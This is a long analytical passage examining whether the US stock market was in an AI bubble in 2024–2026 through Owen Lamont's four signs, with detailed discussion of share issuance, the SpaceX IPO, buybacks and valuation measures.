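| Average, 1999–2024 | 75.3 | 43.9 | 19.2 |
| April 2000 | 76.3 | 72.3 | 48.6 |
| June 2021 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 41.4 |
| October 2024 | 69.2 | 71.5 | 40.7 |

The October 2024 reading was about level with 2021 and some way below 2000. Nearly all the movement comes from the question about prices. Lamont notes that at no point in the survey's history has a majority of investors predicted a fall, so investors almost always expect a rise.

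The survey has produced at least one false alarm. In July 2017, 63 percent of investors said the market was overvalued, but Lamont does not count that period as a bubble. In Japan, its warning came too late. Only 29 percent of Japanese institutional investors called their market overvalued in 1989, near the peak of an enormous bubble. The figure had reached 70 percent by March 1990, when prices were about to fall by nearly half.

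The Irish Times' *Bubble beliefs are growing in the stock market* (2024) reported that the S&P 500 was heading for a second straight annual gain of more than 20 percent, for the first time since 1998 and 1999. Lamont now answered a clear yes on one of the four signs, maybe on another and "not sure" on a third. On issuance, his answer was "No, not yet." He wrote that the bubble was near and added, "Maybe next year."

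### November 2025: a trillion dollars of buybacks

A year later, commentators were comparing AI companies to Ponzi schemes and to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Lamont answered with a series of posts called Bubble Watch. The series began with the argument that companies are the smart money, and *Bubble Watch, Part 2* applied that argument to the whole market.

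US companies had bought back about $1 trillion of their own shares in a year. Their net issuance (shares issued minus shares bought back) in the 12 months to September 2025 was −0.9 percent of the market's value. That was normal for the past 20 years, compared with about +5 percent at the peak of the dot-com bubble. Companies also paid dividends worth 1.2 percent of market value, so investors received a total of 2.1 percent. The market was even further from a bubble by the stricter test of March 2024, which included dividends.

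Lamont cited older episodes to support the comparison. During the South Sea Bubble of 1720, promoters in Britain founded more than 190 companies, four of which survived. More than 600 new firms appeared during the British bicycle mania of the 1890s. He knew of no case in which companies were free to issue shares and prices became outrageously high without a wave of issuance. He made an exception for assets such as Bitcoin, whose supply nobody can increase at will.

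He also thinks issuance helps end bubbles. Optimists push up the price, companies and entrepreneurs respond by creating shares, and eventually the optimists have all the shares they want. This takes time. Pets.com, an online pet shop that became a symbol of the dot-com bubble, was incorporated in February 1999 and went public a year later.

The delay is a problem for Lamont's use of issuance. He reports that net issuance was still slightly negative in March 1999 and reached 5 percent a year later, at the peak. Someone relying on issuance in March 1999 would have concluded that there was no bubble. Lamont drew the milder lesson that the situation could change fast, and he says the market as a whole became really crazy only in 1999 and 2000. Even so, low issuance in late 2025 was better evidence that a bubble had not reached its final stage than that it had not begun.

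*Bubble Watch, Part 3* (Lamont 2025) looks at individual companies. Four of the five largest US companies in November 2025 had reduced their share counts over the previous three years, whereas four of the five largest on the Nasdaq in March 2000 had increased theirs. Some of the companies buying back shares in 2025 were also borrowing heavily to build data centers. Lamont wrote that companies do both when their shares are cheap. Another possible explanation is that interest payments, unlike dividends, reduce a company's tax bill, so a company may prefer to borrow whatever it thinks of its share price.

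### Investors and economists who already saw a bubble

Others had reached the opposite conclusion, including Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. He had bought put options on leading AI companies. These pay off if the share is below a set price when the option expires or is sold, so Burry also had to be right about the timing.

Lamont's *Bubble Watch, Part 4* shows how hard that is with an example from the dot-com years. If someone had correctly judged in February 1999 that internet stocks were wildly overvalued and bought puts on them expiring in August 2000, the puts would have expired worthless. The crash had begun by then, but prices had risen too much beforehand. The example is a reason to be careful about betting against a bubble, but it doesn't show whether Burry was right that there was one.

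The economist Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, also called a bubble before Lamont did. He and Ryan Cummings warned in The New York Times in October 2025 that the stock market was looking like one. They worried that spending on AI and the valuations of AI companies had run far ahead of profits and of what investors were earning. In mid-2026, Bernstein wrote on his blog that the gap had widened (econjared, *updating our ai bubble call*). Edwards (2025) reported in *Anthropic considers IPO despite warnings that excess liquidity is blowing a bubble* that others blamed excess liquidity, meaning too much money available to invest.

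Lamont agreed that the market was expensive and that very heavy investment is a bad sign for future returns. He disagreed with Bernstein mostly about what evidence is enough to call a bubble. Bernstein was willing to call one from spending, prices and profits, while Lamont was waiting for companies to start selling shares.

### January 2026: three signs present

*We are Not in an AI Bubble* has the most detailed of the early readings. Using data through late 2025, Lamont found overvaluation "plausibly present". CAPE and the forward P/E were both slightly below their March 2000 levels. The equity premium was between 1.6 and 2.6 percent, depending on whether he used past or expected earnings. This was low, but it had been zero or negative in the dot-com bubble.

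Lamont had little support from experts for counting overvaluation as a weak yes. Siegel had said in August 2025 that valuations were "hardly bubble territory", and Damodaran estimated the equity premium at 4 to 6 percent. Lamont knew of no respected financial economist who had recently said in public that prices were obviously too high. Prices had also risen less than he had thought necessary. The S&P 500 first passed 7,000 in late January, about a third above its level in March 2024. By the standard he had set in 2024, the answer on overvaluation was still no, so his weak yes was generous to the case for a bubble.

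Lamont found more evidence of bubble beliefs. In October 2025, 67 percent of individual investors surveyed by the brokerage Charles Schwab called the market overvalued. The next month, more professional fund managers told Bank of America that world stock markets were overvalued than at any time since its survey began in 1998. Lamont still relied on Yale figures from October 2024, by then more than a year old, for evidence that investors thought prices were too high but expected them to rise.

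He now saw inflows as well. Foreigners had bought US shares worth about 1 percent of the market in a year, and South Koreans accounted for 9 percent of those purchases. Lamont expected Korean individual investors to be at the center of any full-blown bubble. Americans were buying too, and in March 2025 they moved more money from bank accounts to brokerage accounts than in February 2021, during the craze for GameStop and similar stocks.

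This combination is odd, because in 2024 Lamont had described issuance and inflows as "yoked together". In 2025 foreigners, individuals and companies were all buying, so the sellers must have been other existing shareholders, whom Lamont did not identify.

Share issuance was the only sign of a bubble that Lamont found missing. Net issuance in the 12 months to November 2025 was −0.9 percent of market value. Lamont put the value of US shares at about $65 trillion and said companies were buying around $500 billion more of them each year than they sold.

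In November 2026 he gave a very different figure for almost the same period. As Lichtenberg reports it, companies bought back a net $69 billion in the 12 months to November 2025, after $397 billion in the year before. On a market of $65 trillion, $69 billion is about 0.1 percent. The $500 billion and the $69 billion are both net figures, so they conflict. The $1 trillion of buybacks is consistent with either, because it leaves out the shares that companies issued. Different data may explain part of the gap between the net figures. The January paper used CRSP, a research database of US share prices, while Acadian Asset Management cites both Bloomberg and CRSP for the November 2026 figures.

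The discrepancy matters because so much of the January verdict depended on this sign. If the later figure is right, there was still no wave of issuance in late 2025, but companies were buying back only slightly more stock than they issued. Their net buybacks would also have shrunk by more than four fifths in a year, an early warning of the change to come.

### Why three signs out of four still meant no

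Lamont acknowledged that three signs out of four might be enough for some readers, but he gave most weight to the two that are easiest to measure, overvaluation and issuance. He judged overvaluation a weak yes and issuance a firm no, so he concluded that there was no bubble.

Net issuance is easier to compare across bubbles than inflows or surveys, because it can be calculated in the same way back to the 1920s. Investors have bought shares through different products in each bubble, which makes it hard to compare the inflows of 2025 with those of 1999. Surveys have short histories or none. In April 2024 Lamont refused to draw any conclusion from a Bank of America survey in which 40 percent of fund managers said there was an AI bubble, because nobody knew what a normal answer was.

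But issuance is not necessarily a good guide to whether there is a bubble just because it is easy to measure, and the evidence that it predicts returns for the whole market is weak. Lamont's judgment of 2021 also suggests that in practice he gave issuance more weight than overvaluation. He called 2021 a bubble mostly because of beliefs, issuance and inflows, although shares did not look expensive compared with bonds. In January 2026 he said there was no bubble, even though shares looked more expensive compared with bonds than they had in 2021. Beliefs and inflows were again present, and the main difference was issuance.

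Lamont plotted CAPE against net issuance for every month since 1990 to show how close the market was to a bubble. The two tend to rise together, because companies sell more stock when prices are high. The worst time to buy was March 2000, when both were high, and the best was March 2009, when CAPE was low and companies were buying back shares. November 2025 was not far from March 2000 on the plot, and Lamont wrote that it "wouldn't take much" to move the market into bubble territory.

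Lamont treated the low equity premium as one reason to hold fewer US shares, so his view that there was no bubble was never a recommendation to buy. In *AI and the stock market*, an early 2026 post, he described how shares could do badly without a bubble. The video rental chain Blockbuster was a large public company in 1999, while Netflix, which helped to destroy it, did not list until 2002. If today's public companies are mostly like Blockbuster, their shareholders will lose money even if AI succeeds.

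Lamont came close to arguing against himself in another post from that winter. The fund manager Cathie Wood had said it was reassuring that so many people were worried about a bubble. Lamont replied in *The myth that talking about bubbles prevents bubbles* that people had argued openly about speculation in 1720, 1929 and 1999. He cited a survey from August 2025 in which, by his account, 91 percent of fund managers said US stocks were in a bubble, and he called this "not a good sign". He proposed a rule of thumb that anyone who has to ask whether there is a bubble is probably in one or getting close. He still thought the market was not yet in a bubble.

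Lamont gave the same reason when Fortune interviewed him in late January. CAPE was about 40, compared with 45 at the dot-com peak, and he found it "baffling" that more companies weren't going public. There were already signs that more soon would. The president of Blackstone, the world's largest private equity firm, said it was preparing one of the largest groups of IPOs in its history, and The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI planned to list in the fourth quarter.

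### What Lamont said a bubble would look like

The January paper ended with five things that might happen in a full-blown AI bubble:

- At least one company goes public every business day, and many of the new shares double in price on their first day.
- SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic all go public.
- The Magnificent Seven (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) issue $1 trillion of new shares to pay for their investment.
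- The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, doubles in a year.
- CAPE rises to 80, about its level in Japan in 1989.

Lamont thought that many of these could happen in 2026. He did not say how many would be enough. The list describes an extreme case, since even the dot-com bubble, which he considers a clear bubble, would have fallen far short on CAPE.

In *Waiting for the IPO wave*, Lamont used Ritter's data to count 677 US IPOs in 1996, 311 in 2021 and 90 in 2025. There were more than 400 in 1999, and the average since 1980 is about 200 a year. As a quick check, he suggested counting the past week's IPOs and said that fewer than five probably means there is no bubble.

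The number of IPOs can mislead, because it peaked in 1996, several years before the market did. Lamont prefers to divide the total market capitalization of newly listed companies by the value of the whole market. This gives about 5 percent in 1999, 3 percent in 2021 and 1 percent in 2025, an average year.

The shortage of IPOs could have other causes. Regulation has made it more expensive to be a public company, and successful start-ups can raise money privately or sell themselves to a larger firm. Lamont replied that these things were also true in 2021, when hundreds of companies went public. His reply works well against the regulation explanation, since the main law people blame dates from 2002. It is less convincing for AI companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic could raise very large sums from private investors without listing. Lamont allowed that there might be a bubble in private markets,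 which his definition leaves out. The stronger part of his case was that public companies were buying back shares, which private funding does not explain.

He then said in advance that it would count as a wave if SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic all went public at $1 trillion each, or if 300 companies went public at $10 billion each. Either would bring $3 trillion of shares to the market, or nearly 5 percent of its value, as in 1999. If only one of the three went public, that would not count, since a single company may have its own reasons for doing so.

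Lamont's rule is clear for companies worth $1 trillion, each of which would add about 1.5 percent to the market, but less clear for larger ones. A single company worth $2 trillion would add about 3 percent, as much as all the IPOs of 2021 combined, yet it would not count as a wave under the rule.

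## 2026: companies turn from buying their shares to selling them

When 2026 began, US companies had been reducing the supply of their own shares for about two decades. Salkunrakentaja's *Mitä tapahtuu, kun osakeannit korvaavat takaisinostot* (2026), an article on a Finnish investment site, cites Goldman Sachs figures in which net supply had been negative since 2004. The investor Christopher Bloomstran calculated that falling share counts added 0.7 percentage points a year to the return of the S&P 500 between 2011 and 2021, and 2.6 points a year to the returns of five giant technology companies.

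By November 2026, Lamont was counting $2.4 trillion of net share sales over 12 months. More than 90 percent came from one company, so the strength of his evidence depends heavily on how one counts those sales.

### The year's big sales

The change began before the famous deals. US nonfinancial companies had already issued more shares than they bought back in the first quarter, according to Jonas Goltermann of the consultancy Capital Economics, whom Fortune (2026) quoted in June.

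In early June Alphabet, Google's parent company, sold about $85 billion of shares to pay for AI infrastructure. It is one of the most profitable companies in the world, and it had not raised money this way since 2006, according to Swedroe in *The Smartest Money*.

SpaceX followed about a week later, on 12 June. Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns the Grok chatbot, planned to raise $75 billion at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion, according to The National's *Does the current US IPO frenzy signal the peak* (2026). It raised $85.7 billion, according to a Reuters report in Daily Maverick. This was the largest IPO in history, though Fortune (2026) reported beforehand that SpaceX expected to offer only 4 percent of its shares.

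That same week Lamont wrote on his blog that "the season of chaos is at hand". Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist who said ‘no bubble’ just sounded the alarm*, presented this as a change of tone from February, when Lamont had found only three of his four signs. The lines Lichtenberg quoted are about volatility and dispersion (how much the returns of individual shares differ). Prices can swing widely without being too high, so the June warning was a weaker claim than Lamont's in November.

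SpaceX soon agreed to buy Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, for $60 billion, paid entirely in its new shares. Mackintosh (2026), in *All the Money Flooding Into AI Is a Giant Warning Sign*, treated the purchase as part of a rush by companies to issue shares, and argued that stocks are probably very overpriced when companies as a group become sellers of their own shares.

By November Meta, the owner of Facebook, had announced plans to raise nearly $98 billion from shareholders for its AI spending. Alphabet and Meta had been among the biggest buyers of their own shares. The software company Oracle had issued shares too.

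SpaceX raised more than all other IPOs in the first half of 2026 combined. The US Securities and Exchange Commission counted 208 IPOs in that period, up from 180 a year earlier, according to Newsfile's *SEC Publishes Updated Market Statistics, Highlighting Increase in IPOs and Proceeds Raised* (2026). (Its count is much broader than Ritter's, which was only 90 for all of 2025.) Proceeds rose from $27 billion to $137 billion, or to about $51 billion without SpaceX.

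Listed companies raised $111 billion in follow-on offerings, which are share sales after an IPO. This was $27 billion more than in the first half of 2025, but Alphabet alone had sold about $85 billion of shares. Unless the commission's total leaves out part of Alphabet's sale, the other companies together raised less than they had a year earlier.

### What the $2.4 trillion contains

Lamont published his totals in November in *The smart money is selling equity*, on Acadian Asset Management's website. Over the 12 months to 12 November 2026, US companies issued a net $2.4 trillion of shares, or 3.1 percent of the market's value. They had bought back a net $69 billion in the previous 12 months and $397 billion in the year before that. The new figure was below the peaks of 1999–2000 and 2021.

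SpaceX accounts for $2.2 trillion of the total, as Lichtenberg reports, because Lamont counts it at full market value. Without SpaceX, net issuance was $192 billion. Lamont's percentage implies a total market value of about $77 trillion ($2.4 trillion ÷ 0.031), which makes it possible to work out the figure in three ways:

| How SpaceX is counted | Net issuance ($ billion) | Share of market value (%) |
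|---|---|---|
| At full market value | 2,392 | 3.1 |
| At the cash it raised in its IPO | 278 | 0.36 |
| Left out | 192 | 0.25 |

All three figures are positive, so companies switched from buying their shares to selling them. But the top figure is more than eight times the middle one. Adding the $60 billion of shares for Cursor would raise the middle figure only to 0.44 percent.

There are good reasons to use full market value. Lamont counted the companies that listed in 1999 and 2021 the same way, so 3.1 percent is the right number to compare with those peaks, rather than 0.36 percent. The original owners can also sell their shares later, usually after a lock-up, a period following an IPO when insiders and early investors may not sell. When a large company lists less than 10 percent of its shares, the portion available to the public has historically grown to about 46 percent a year later,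 according to Goldman Sachs data in Fortune.

GMO, an investment firm, expects holders to sell about 35 percent of SpaceX. Counting only that portion instead of the whole company would give total net issuance of roughly $960 billion, or 1.2 percent of market value. This may be the most realistic estimate of how much stock other investors will have to buy, but most of the selling would happen after November 2026.

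Full market value fits less well with Lamont's reason for watching issuance, because a company gains from an overpriced share only when it sells it. SpaceX sold about 4 percent of itself, and its existing owners kept nearly all the rest. They may have wanted to sell more and been unable to, but so far they have not acted like people getting rid of an overpriced asset.

Counting SpaceX's full value as issuance also makes the measure depend on the share price. SpaceX planned to list at $1.77 trillion, but Lamont's figure is $2.2 trillion. The Irish Times attributes the $2.2 trillion to the flotation and later share issuance, but the Cursor purchase would explain only $60 billion of the difference. Most of the rest presumably comes from a rise in the share price once trading began. If investors had valued SpaceX 10 percent higher, "issuance" would have risen by about $220 billion, more than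 the net issuance of every other US company combined, although SpaceX would have sold no additional shares. Overvaluation and issuance are supposed to be separate signs of a bubble, but with a listing this large they partly measure the same thing.

### Whether one company makes a wave

Lamont called the SpaceX question "tough". He told Lichtenberg, "I think one company is not enough to constitute a ‘wave of issuance,’" which agrees with the rule he set the previous winter. But he added that a few companies now make up a large part of the market, so perhaps waves of issuance should also be concentrated in a few companies.

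This second thought is consistent with his definition of the market, which weights each company by its size, but it is weaker as an argument about what companies know. When hundreds of companies go public in a year, hundreds of sets of owners have decided the price is good enough. SpaceX's listing was one decision, in a company that Musk dominates, and its owners may have had reasons that had little to do with the price of other shares. Lamont had dismissed Saudi Aramco's record IPO on those grounds.

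The Magnificent Seven offer stronger evidence of a wave of share issuance than SpaceX does. In the year to November 2024 these companies bought back a net $144 billion of their shares. Two years later they issued a net $276 billion. Alphabet and Meta switched from buying to issuing at about the same time as Tesla sharply increased its issuance. The seven companies' total is still only a little over a quarter of the $1 trillion that Lamont imagined them issuing in a full-blown bubble.

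But $276 billion is more than the $192 billion that all companies except SpaceX issued. The remaining companies must have been net buyers:

| Net issuance ($ billion) | Year to November 2024 | Year to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | – | 2,200 |
| Magnificent Seven | −144 | 276 |
| All other US companies | −253 | −84 |
| Total | −397 | 2,392 |

The figures for all other companies come from subtraction, so they are right only if Lamont measured each group in the same way over the same months. If he did, these thousands of listed US companies together were still buying back $84 billion more of their shares than they issued, even counting the year's other new listings at their full value.

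Net buybacks by companies other than SpaceX and the Magnificent Seven fell by two thirds in two years. This decline made up about 30 percent of the two-year change outside SpaceX, and the Magnificent Seven accounted for the other 70 percent. The movement toward issuance was therefore fairly broad, but only those eight companies account for the change from net buying to net selling. Mackintosh is right that companies as a group have become sellers, but this isn't true of most of the market.

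### The January and November figures do not match

Lamont's January figure of −0.9 percent for late 2025 conflicts with his November post, which gives net buybacks of $69 billion, or about 0.1 percent of market value. His figures for the 2021 peak also differ, from just above 2 percent in the January chart to above 3.1 percent in the November post.

The 2025 figure has therefore risen by about 0.8 percentage points and the 2021 figure by at least one point. A single error would be unlikely to raise both, so Lamont has probably changed his data or method.

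The gap between the two series may come from how they treat new listings. By Lamont's count, newly listed companies were worth about 1 percent of the market in 2025 and 3 percent in 2021. If the January series included only some of that value and the November series includes all of it, the November figures would be higher for both years, and the difference would be larger for 2021. This is a guess, but Federal Reserve figures, which record money raised and paid out instead of the value of whole companies, give it a little support. For nonfinancial companies, banks, insurers and other financial firms, excluding investment funds, they show net buybacks of about $490 billion in 2025. That is much closer to the $500 billion a year that Lamont gave in January than to $69 billion.

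On the November series, net issuance rose from −0.1 to 3.1 percent, or to 0.25 percent without SpaceX. The January post's figure of −0.9 percent is not comparable with the 3.1 percent. If the January method would also have given a figure about 0.8 points lower in 2026, then companies other than SpaceX would still have been net buyers, by about half a percent of market value. Outside SpaceX, the change from net buying to net selling, which matters most to Lamont's argument, is small enough for a difference in method to reverse it.

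### What the Federal Reserve's figures show

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, publishes its own estimates of how much companies raise and pay out. According to the Reuters report, net equity issuance "reached $612.8 billion in the second quarter" of 2026, after $205.1 billion in the first quarter and −$602.9 billion in 2023. The second-quarter figure is an annual rate, meaning the total for a full year if companies kept issuing at that quarter's pace.

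The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) reports quarterly figures as seasonally adjusted annual rates. Its June edition put first-quarter net issuance by nonfinancial companies at $124.4 billion, before later revision. That annual rate is equivalent to $31.1 billion over the three months, which is close to the $25.2 billion in a version that is not annualized, FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Corporate Equities; Liability (Excluding Ereits), Transactions* (2026). FRED is the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and its version omits certain property companies.

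Net issuance in the second quarter was therefore about $153 billion. Alphabet and SpaceX together raised about $171 billion in June. If the Federal Reserve counted both sales in full in that quarter, all other nonfinancial companies combined still bought slightly more stock than they issued, which agrees with the calculation from Lamont's totals.

The figures also support Lamont's case in one respect, because the recent wave of share sales, measured in dollars rather than as a share of market value, is already larger than the one in 2021, which he considers a bubble. Nonfinancial companies raised about $204 billion net in the first half of 2026. In 2021, when Lamont's measure reached one of its peaks, they still bought back $75.4 billion more than they raised, according to FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Corporate Equities; Liability, Transactions* (2026).

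These data cover somewhat different companies from Lamont's. They include private corporations, so the total may include some of the money AI start-ups raised privately. They exclude banks, many of which are still buying back shares. Financial holding companies, most of them the parents of banks, had net buybacks at an annual rate of $183.6 billion in the first quarter. That almost offsets the revised figure of $205.1 billion for nonfinancial companies, so share sales and buybacks by US companies as a whole were close to balanced that quarter.

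The top line of the table, which shows net issuance of $1.1 trillion in 2025, is also a poor measure of whether companies are selling shares, because it includes exchange-traded funds. These funds create new shares when investors put money into them. They issued almost $1.5 trillion that year, while nonfinancial companies bought back a net $304 billion.

Wall Street's estimates are closer to the smaller versions of Lamont's figure. Goldman Sachs expected net supply to be almost zero in 2026 and perhaps positive in 2027, according to Salkunrakentaja. UBS's *Record equity issuance shouldn't be a headwind for equity markets* estimated that issuance before buybacks would be a record in dollars but only slightly above its long-run average relative to the value of shares the public can trade, and that buybacks could still leave net supply shrinking. Like other banks, UBS earns fees from share sales,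 but it is right that a market worth more than $70 trillion will produce record dollar amounts of issuance even in ordinary years.

### The test from March 2024

Lamont's March 2024 test for issuance was harder to meet because it compared the cash that companies raised with the sum of their buybacks and dividends. The November totals leave out dividends.

In the year to September 2025, companies paid dividends of about 1.2 percent of market value at the time, or close to $800 billion. The same percentage of $77 trillion would be more than $900 billion. Companies issued a net $278 billion of shares, counting SpaceX at the cash it raised. This overstates the cash they received, because it includes shares they gave to employees or used to buy other companies, and counts other new listings at full value. So companies were still paying shareholders at least $500 billion a year more than they took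 in from them.

The second quarter by itself did not meet the standard either. Its annual rate of $613 billion, which includes the largest IPO in history and one of the largest follow-on sales, is less than a year's dividends.

Lamont's total meets the test only if SpaceX counts at full value, which leaves 1.9 percent after subtracting about 1.2 percent from 3.1 percent. But the test was about cash, and investors did not pay $2.2 trillion in cash for SpaceX shares. Ritter told Reuters that buybacks of about $1 trillion a year, together with dividends, had long "swamped" the money companies raised. Reuters fairly describes this balance as now shifting. By November 2026, issuance had moved a long way toward the standard Lamont published before he had a view to defend, but it still did not meet it.

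Lamont's later measure is still reasonable, because issuance minus buybacks is the usual measure in research on single companies, and a dividend is weaker evidence than a buyback that managers think their shares are cheap. But a reader who applies his original test would count three signs in November 2026, as Lamont did in January.

### Overpriced shares or expensive data centers

Lamont told Fortune that companies might be selling because their shares were overpriced, because they needed money for data centers, or both. He acknowledged to Reuters that a technology that might transform the economy is a legitimate reason to raise money, but said that a wave of investment and a wave of issuance "together tell me that the stock market's overvalued".

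The explanations are hard to separate because a high share price makes building more attractive. Suppose a data center costs $100 million and will earn $8 million a year forever. If shareholders demand a return of 10 percent a year, it is worth $80 million to them, and the company should not build it. If they accept 6 percent, it is worth $133 million, and the company should sell shares and build it. The company then needs the money, but it would not have needed it if its share price had been lower.

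Shareholders might hold shares that will earn 6 percent for two reasons. They may expect that return and accept it, perhaps because they consider shares less risky than they used to. Or they may expect 15 percent because they are too optimistic about AI. Salkunrakentaja calls these the rational and behavioral accounts of issuance. Under both, companies invest heavily and issue many new shares, and returns are low afterward, but investors are disappointed only under the behavioral account.

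The distinction matters a great deal for Lamont's estimate because his definition of a bubble requires an obviously overvalued asset. If investors have knowingly accepted low returns, companies can issue trillions of dollars of shares without there being a bubble. The distinction may hardly matter to someone deciding how many shares to own.

In Baker and Wurgler's historical data, high investment did not come before poor market returns. This counts against the rational account and gives some support to the behavioral one. It also casts some doubt on Lamont's remark to Reuters, in which he treats an investment boom as a warning by itself.

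### The choice between debt and shares

A company that only needs money can usually borrow it and get a tax advantage. If it sells shares instead, it may think its shares are expensive compared with its debt. This makes Alphabet's sale more informative than SpaceX's. Alphabet is very profitable and could presumably have borrowed much more. SpaceX was losing money when it listed, according to The National, and lenders are less willing to finance a company that may not be able to pay interest.

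The combined figures for nonfinancial companies show a marked change from one quarter to the next. The debt figures come from FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Debt Securities; Liability, Transactions*, and all amounts are annual rates:

| Net amount raised ($ billion, annual rate) | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 205.1 | 612.8 |
| Debt securities | 646.0 | 202.8 |
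| Total | 851.1 | 815.6 |
| Shares as a portion of the total | 24% | 75% |

The total companies raised fell slightly, while the portion that came from selling shares tripled. If they had sold shares only because they needed more money, the total should have risen. Instead, they replaced other funding with share sales, as one would expect if they thought their shares were expensive.

Two sales in June produced most of this change, however, and it covers only one quarter. Debt securities also include short-term borrowing, which goes up and down quickly. Net issuance of corporate bonds alone fell less, from $481.8 billion to $333.2 billion, according to FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Corporate Bonds; Liability (Excluding Ereits), Transactions*, so net issuance of bonds and shares combined went up.

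Companies may also have turned to shareholders because borrowing had become harder. Interest rates rose in 2026, and the largest builders of data centers had already borrowed heavily. *From Stock Repurchases to AI Capex* (Short, 2026) gives the example of Oracle, which was constrained in the fall of 2025 by the price of insurance against its default. A company that has borrowed as much as its lenders will comfortably allow has to sell shares to keep building, whatever it thinks of their price.

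A better test would compare what shareholders and lenders believe about the same company. Hui Chen, Zhiyao Chen and Jun Li proposed a way to do this in an August 2026 paper, which Swedroe, in *When a Company’s Stock and Bonds Disagree*, summarizes. They start from the credit spread, the extra interest that a company's bonds pay to compensate for the risk of default. From the share price, the volatility of the shares and the amount of debt, they calculate what the spread would be if bondholders were as confident as shareholders. Then they subtract:

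debt-equity spread = actual credit spread − credit spread implied by the share price

Suppose a company's bonds pay 1.5 percentage points of extra interest, but the default risk implied by its share price would justify only 1 point. The debt-equity spread is 0.5 points, so the shares are expensive relative to the bonds. Chen and colleagues found that this spread predicted returns on shares and bonds in opposite directions for US nonfinancial companies from 1980 to 2022.

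If Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had unusually high debt-equity spreads just before they sold shares, that would support the overpricing explanation. If their spreads were normal, a need for money would seem the more likely explanation. But the spread could be small even if the shares were overpriced, because shareholders and lenders may both be too optimistic.

### Sales by companies that are not building

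If the whole market is overpriced, companies with no data centers to pay for should also be tempted to sell shares, because a bank or a restaurant chain gains as much from selling an overpriced share as Meta does. So far there is little sign of this. In June, Short cited research by J.P. Morgan Asset Management which found that buybacks by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers, had fallen 64 percent in a year, while total US buybacks reached a record in dollars. Financial and energy companies were buying back more. By Lamont's figures, US companies outside SpaceX and the Magnificent Seven were still net buyers of their own shares by November.

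The strongest evidence for the funding explanation is that most of the companies that turned into sellers have enormous construction bills, while many of the others behave as if their shares were fairly priced or cheap.

It is less damaging to a narrower version of the overpricing explanation, in which only AI shares are too expensive. The companies whose shares have gained most from excitement about AI are largely the ones building data centers, so both explanations predict that the same companies will sell shares. A bubble in AI shares alone could also be large enough to meet Lamont's definition, because he weights companies by size and the Magnificent Seven make up about a third of the S&P 500. But he would then have to explain why a measure of the whole market is the right way to detect it.

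Share sales by AI companies for purposes other than construction would be better evidence of what they think of their own shares. SpaceX, for example, paid for Cursor in shares, so the deal raised no money for chips or electricity. Mackintosh interprets it as Musk using expensive stock to buy a popular product that he lacked, which is what a company with overpriced shares ought to do. But Cursor's price may have been inflated too. If SpaceX exchanged one overpriced asset for another, its shareholders gained nothing, and the deal is weaker evidence of what SpaceX thinks of its own shares.

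The timing of share sales should eventually help show why companies are selling, too. If Meta is determined to build, it has to find its $98 billion whether its share price is high or low, just as banks had to sell shares at very low prices after the 2008 crisis. A company selling mainly to take advantage of a high price would postpone the sale after a large fall, and might go back to buying its own shares.

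## November 2026: the other three signs, and the case that there is no bubble

Companies may have sold shares in 2026 because prices were high or because they had data centers to pay for, so Lamont's estimate also needs support from overvaluation, bubble beliefs and inflows. In January he already saw all three, though he saw only weak signs of overvaluation. In November he told Fortune, "I think we basically have all four horsemen now." But by then shares looked expensive compared with past profits and fairly cheap compared with forecast profits, and many investors had become gloomier.

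### How higher interest rates make shares more expensive

Lamont thinks the case for overvaluation grew stronger in 2026 because real long-term interest rates rose by about one percentage point, Lichtenberg reports. The real rate is what a bond pays after inflation. When it goes up, investors can earn more from safe bonds, so a given share price is harder to justify.

Suppose shares cost 20 times yearly earnings. Each $100 of shares then earns $5 a year, or 5 percent. If bonds pay 2 percent after inflation, the equity premium is roughly 3 points. If bonds instead pay 3 percent after inflation, the premium falls to 2 points, even with share prices and profits unchanged. To restore the 3-point premium, shares would have to earn 6 percent of their price. At the same profits, that means a price of 16.7 times earnings, about 17 percent lower.

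The same change in the real rate affects share prices more when shares are expensive. At 40 times earnings, shares earn only 2.5 percent of their price. To make up for a one-point rise in the real rate, they would have to earn 3.5 percent, so the P/E would have to fall to 28.6 and the price by 29 percent. This arithmetic leaves out faster profit growth, which could offset the higher rate if investors came to expect it.

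Lamont told Fortune that this was "not a slam dunk case" and that the market might be overvalued but was "not absurdly overvalued". That is a large concession, because his definition of a bubble requires an obviously overvalued asset.

### Past and expected profits give different answers

CAPE, which compares stock prices with the past ten years' profits, was 40.1 in October 2026, its sixth month in a row above 40. The provisional November figure was 39.4, according to a German market report, *S&P 500 Bewertung* (2026). The record is 44.2, set in December 1999, and the median since 1881 is 16.6.

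The same report cites an analysis in which US shares lost an average of 30 percent in the three years after CAPE reached 40, and at least 10 percent in every case. But nearly all the months in that analysis belong to the dot-com bubble, so it is close to a single case. CAPE has also been above 30 since July 2017, and the market has returned about 11 percent a year after inflation in that time. *Shiller CAPE Ratio* (Leger, 2026) treats a high reading as a sign of low long-term returns, not of an imminent crash.

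Forward P/E gives nearly the opposite result. It fell to 17.7 on 5 November, its lowest level since November 2023 and below its ten-year average of 19.1, according to finanzen.at's *The S&P 500 Looks Cheaper Than It Has in Over 3 Years* (2026). It fell partly because share prices dropped after the midterm elections, but mainly because earnings forecasts jumped. Expected earnings had risen 34 percent since the start of the year and share prices only 7 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7, Below Its 10-Year Average* (2026). These figures imply a forward P/E of about 22 in January (17.7 × 1.34 ÷ 1.07).

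Lamont's interest-rate argument applies when the P/E is unchanged, and CAPE was the only P/E measure that stayed roughly the same. The November equity premiums in the table below are his January premiums plus the change in earnings per dollar of share price, minus one percentage point for the higher real rate, so they are rough.

| | January 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CAPE | about 40 | 39.4 |
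| Equity premium using past earnings (%) | 1.6 | about 0.6 |
| Forward P/E | about 22 | 17.7 |
| Equity premium using expected earnings (%) | 2.6 | about 2.7 |

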